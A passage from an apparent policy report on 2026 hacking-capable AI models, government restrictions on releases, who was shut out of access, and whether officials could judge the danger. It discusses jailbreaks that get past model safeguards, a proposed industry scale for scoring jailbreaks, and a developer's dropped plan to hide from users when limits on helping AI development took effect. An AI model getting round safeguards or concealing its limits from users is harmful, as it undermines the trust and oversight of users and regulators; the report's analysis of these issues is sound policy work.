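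Those examples show that some important repairs were made, but not how many. VibeCodeHQ reports that in April Anthropic said more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired. The figure is less damning because Mythos had found many of the flaws only weeks earlier and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. Still, the model could evidently find flaws much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the flaws its partners had fixed. Its August announcement added $35 million in credits, partly for repairs to open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

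Defenders had little time before similar models reached the public, as Sol became generally available 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI found Sol competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability while generating about a third as much text. Sol's safeguards made it harder to misuse, but anyone who got past them would have had a model with comparable hacking ability, as measured by that test.

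Free open-weight equivalents, whose safeguards can't be enforced, will probably take longer. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, one comparable to Mythos Preview would appear around October or November 2026. A reasonable estimate of the head start is therefore three to seven months. That is long enough for a large company to fix its most serious flaws, but often too short for a hospital that has to wait for suppliers to update old equipment.

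### Who was shut out

Companies outside the approved groups had to defend themselves with weaker tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that AI developers were helping decide which defenders could use the most advanced tools, in an industry where companies had competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. An approved security firm can offer its customers better work than an equally skilled competitor still waiting for approval.

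The June order partly addressed this by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Although it too requires a paid business plan, Claude Security should also help small businesses, because reviewing a suggested repair takes less expertise than directing Mythos.

Foreign users had the least say. The directive made no distinction between a German hospital and a foreign spy, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. Even under the October rules, a European grid operator that wants the highest tier has to pass a review involving the US government. The US has a legitimate interest in keeping attack tools away from hostile states, but these restrictions give allied countries a good reason to build or buy models they can control.

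Developers may also use restrictions to protect themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes limits on Fable 5 helping people develop advanced language models. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development, while critics suspected it did not want to help competitors. Anthropic at first planned to hide from users when these limits took effect, but dropped that plan after complaints.

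### Whether officials could judge the danger

Many security experts thought the government had misjudged Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the directive had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk in Fable 5 that was absent from other public models, including Chinese ones. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that researchers signed open letters calling for Fable 5's return and that members of Congress from both parties asked for the directive's legal justification.

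Anthropic's tests support Stamos. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach this conclusion, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could check the results.

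The Center for AI Safety explained why the government might still have been right to worry. Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If users could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable 5 would be almost as dangerous as Mythos 5, and governments intervene when other technologies pose such large risks. Anthropic also admitted that someone would probably eventually find a jailbreak that worked across many hacking tasks. It acknowledged a related problem in November, when it paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved.

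This is a good case for giving some public authority the power to stop a release, but a weaker defence of the June directive, because the known jailbreak was narrow. The directive also barred people by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the same method. The US government was among those who had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so officials had already had a chance to raise concerns.

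Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, which could make such decisions less arbitrary. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it gives a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the method in Amazon's report would score low on the first two. But the companies would be writing a standard for their own products, so regulators would need to test it independently.

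The government has people who can do that, but it has also made their work harder to check. The NSA's tests are classified, and the Center for AI Safety noted reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The center also cited a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for cyberattacks. If so, the agency that decides which models need special handling also benefits from having the best ones before its adversaries do.

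The Trump administration's quarrels with Anthropic added to the suspicion. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks blamed Anthropic's chief executive for alarming Washington about Mythos, though he accepted there was "some truth" in the warning. These accounts contain no public evidence that the dispute caused the directive, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because the government did not publish its reasons.

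Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as Congress set up a fair and transparent process based on technical evidence. The June letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence to Anthropic only verbally before the company switched off a model available to hundreds of millions of people. A law could require officials to put such evidence in writing and give the developer a quick way to challenge it.
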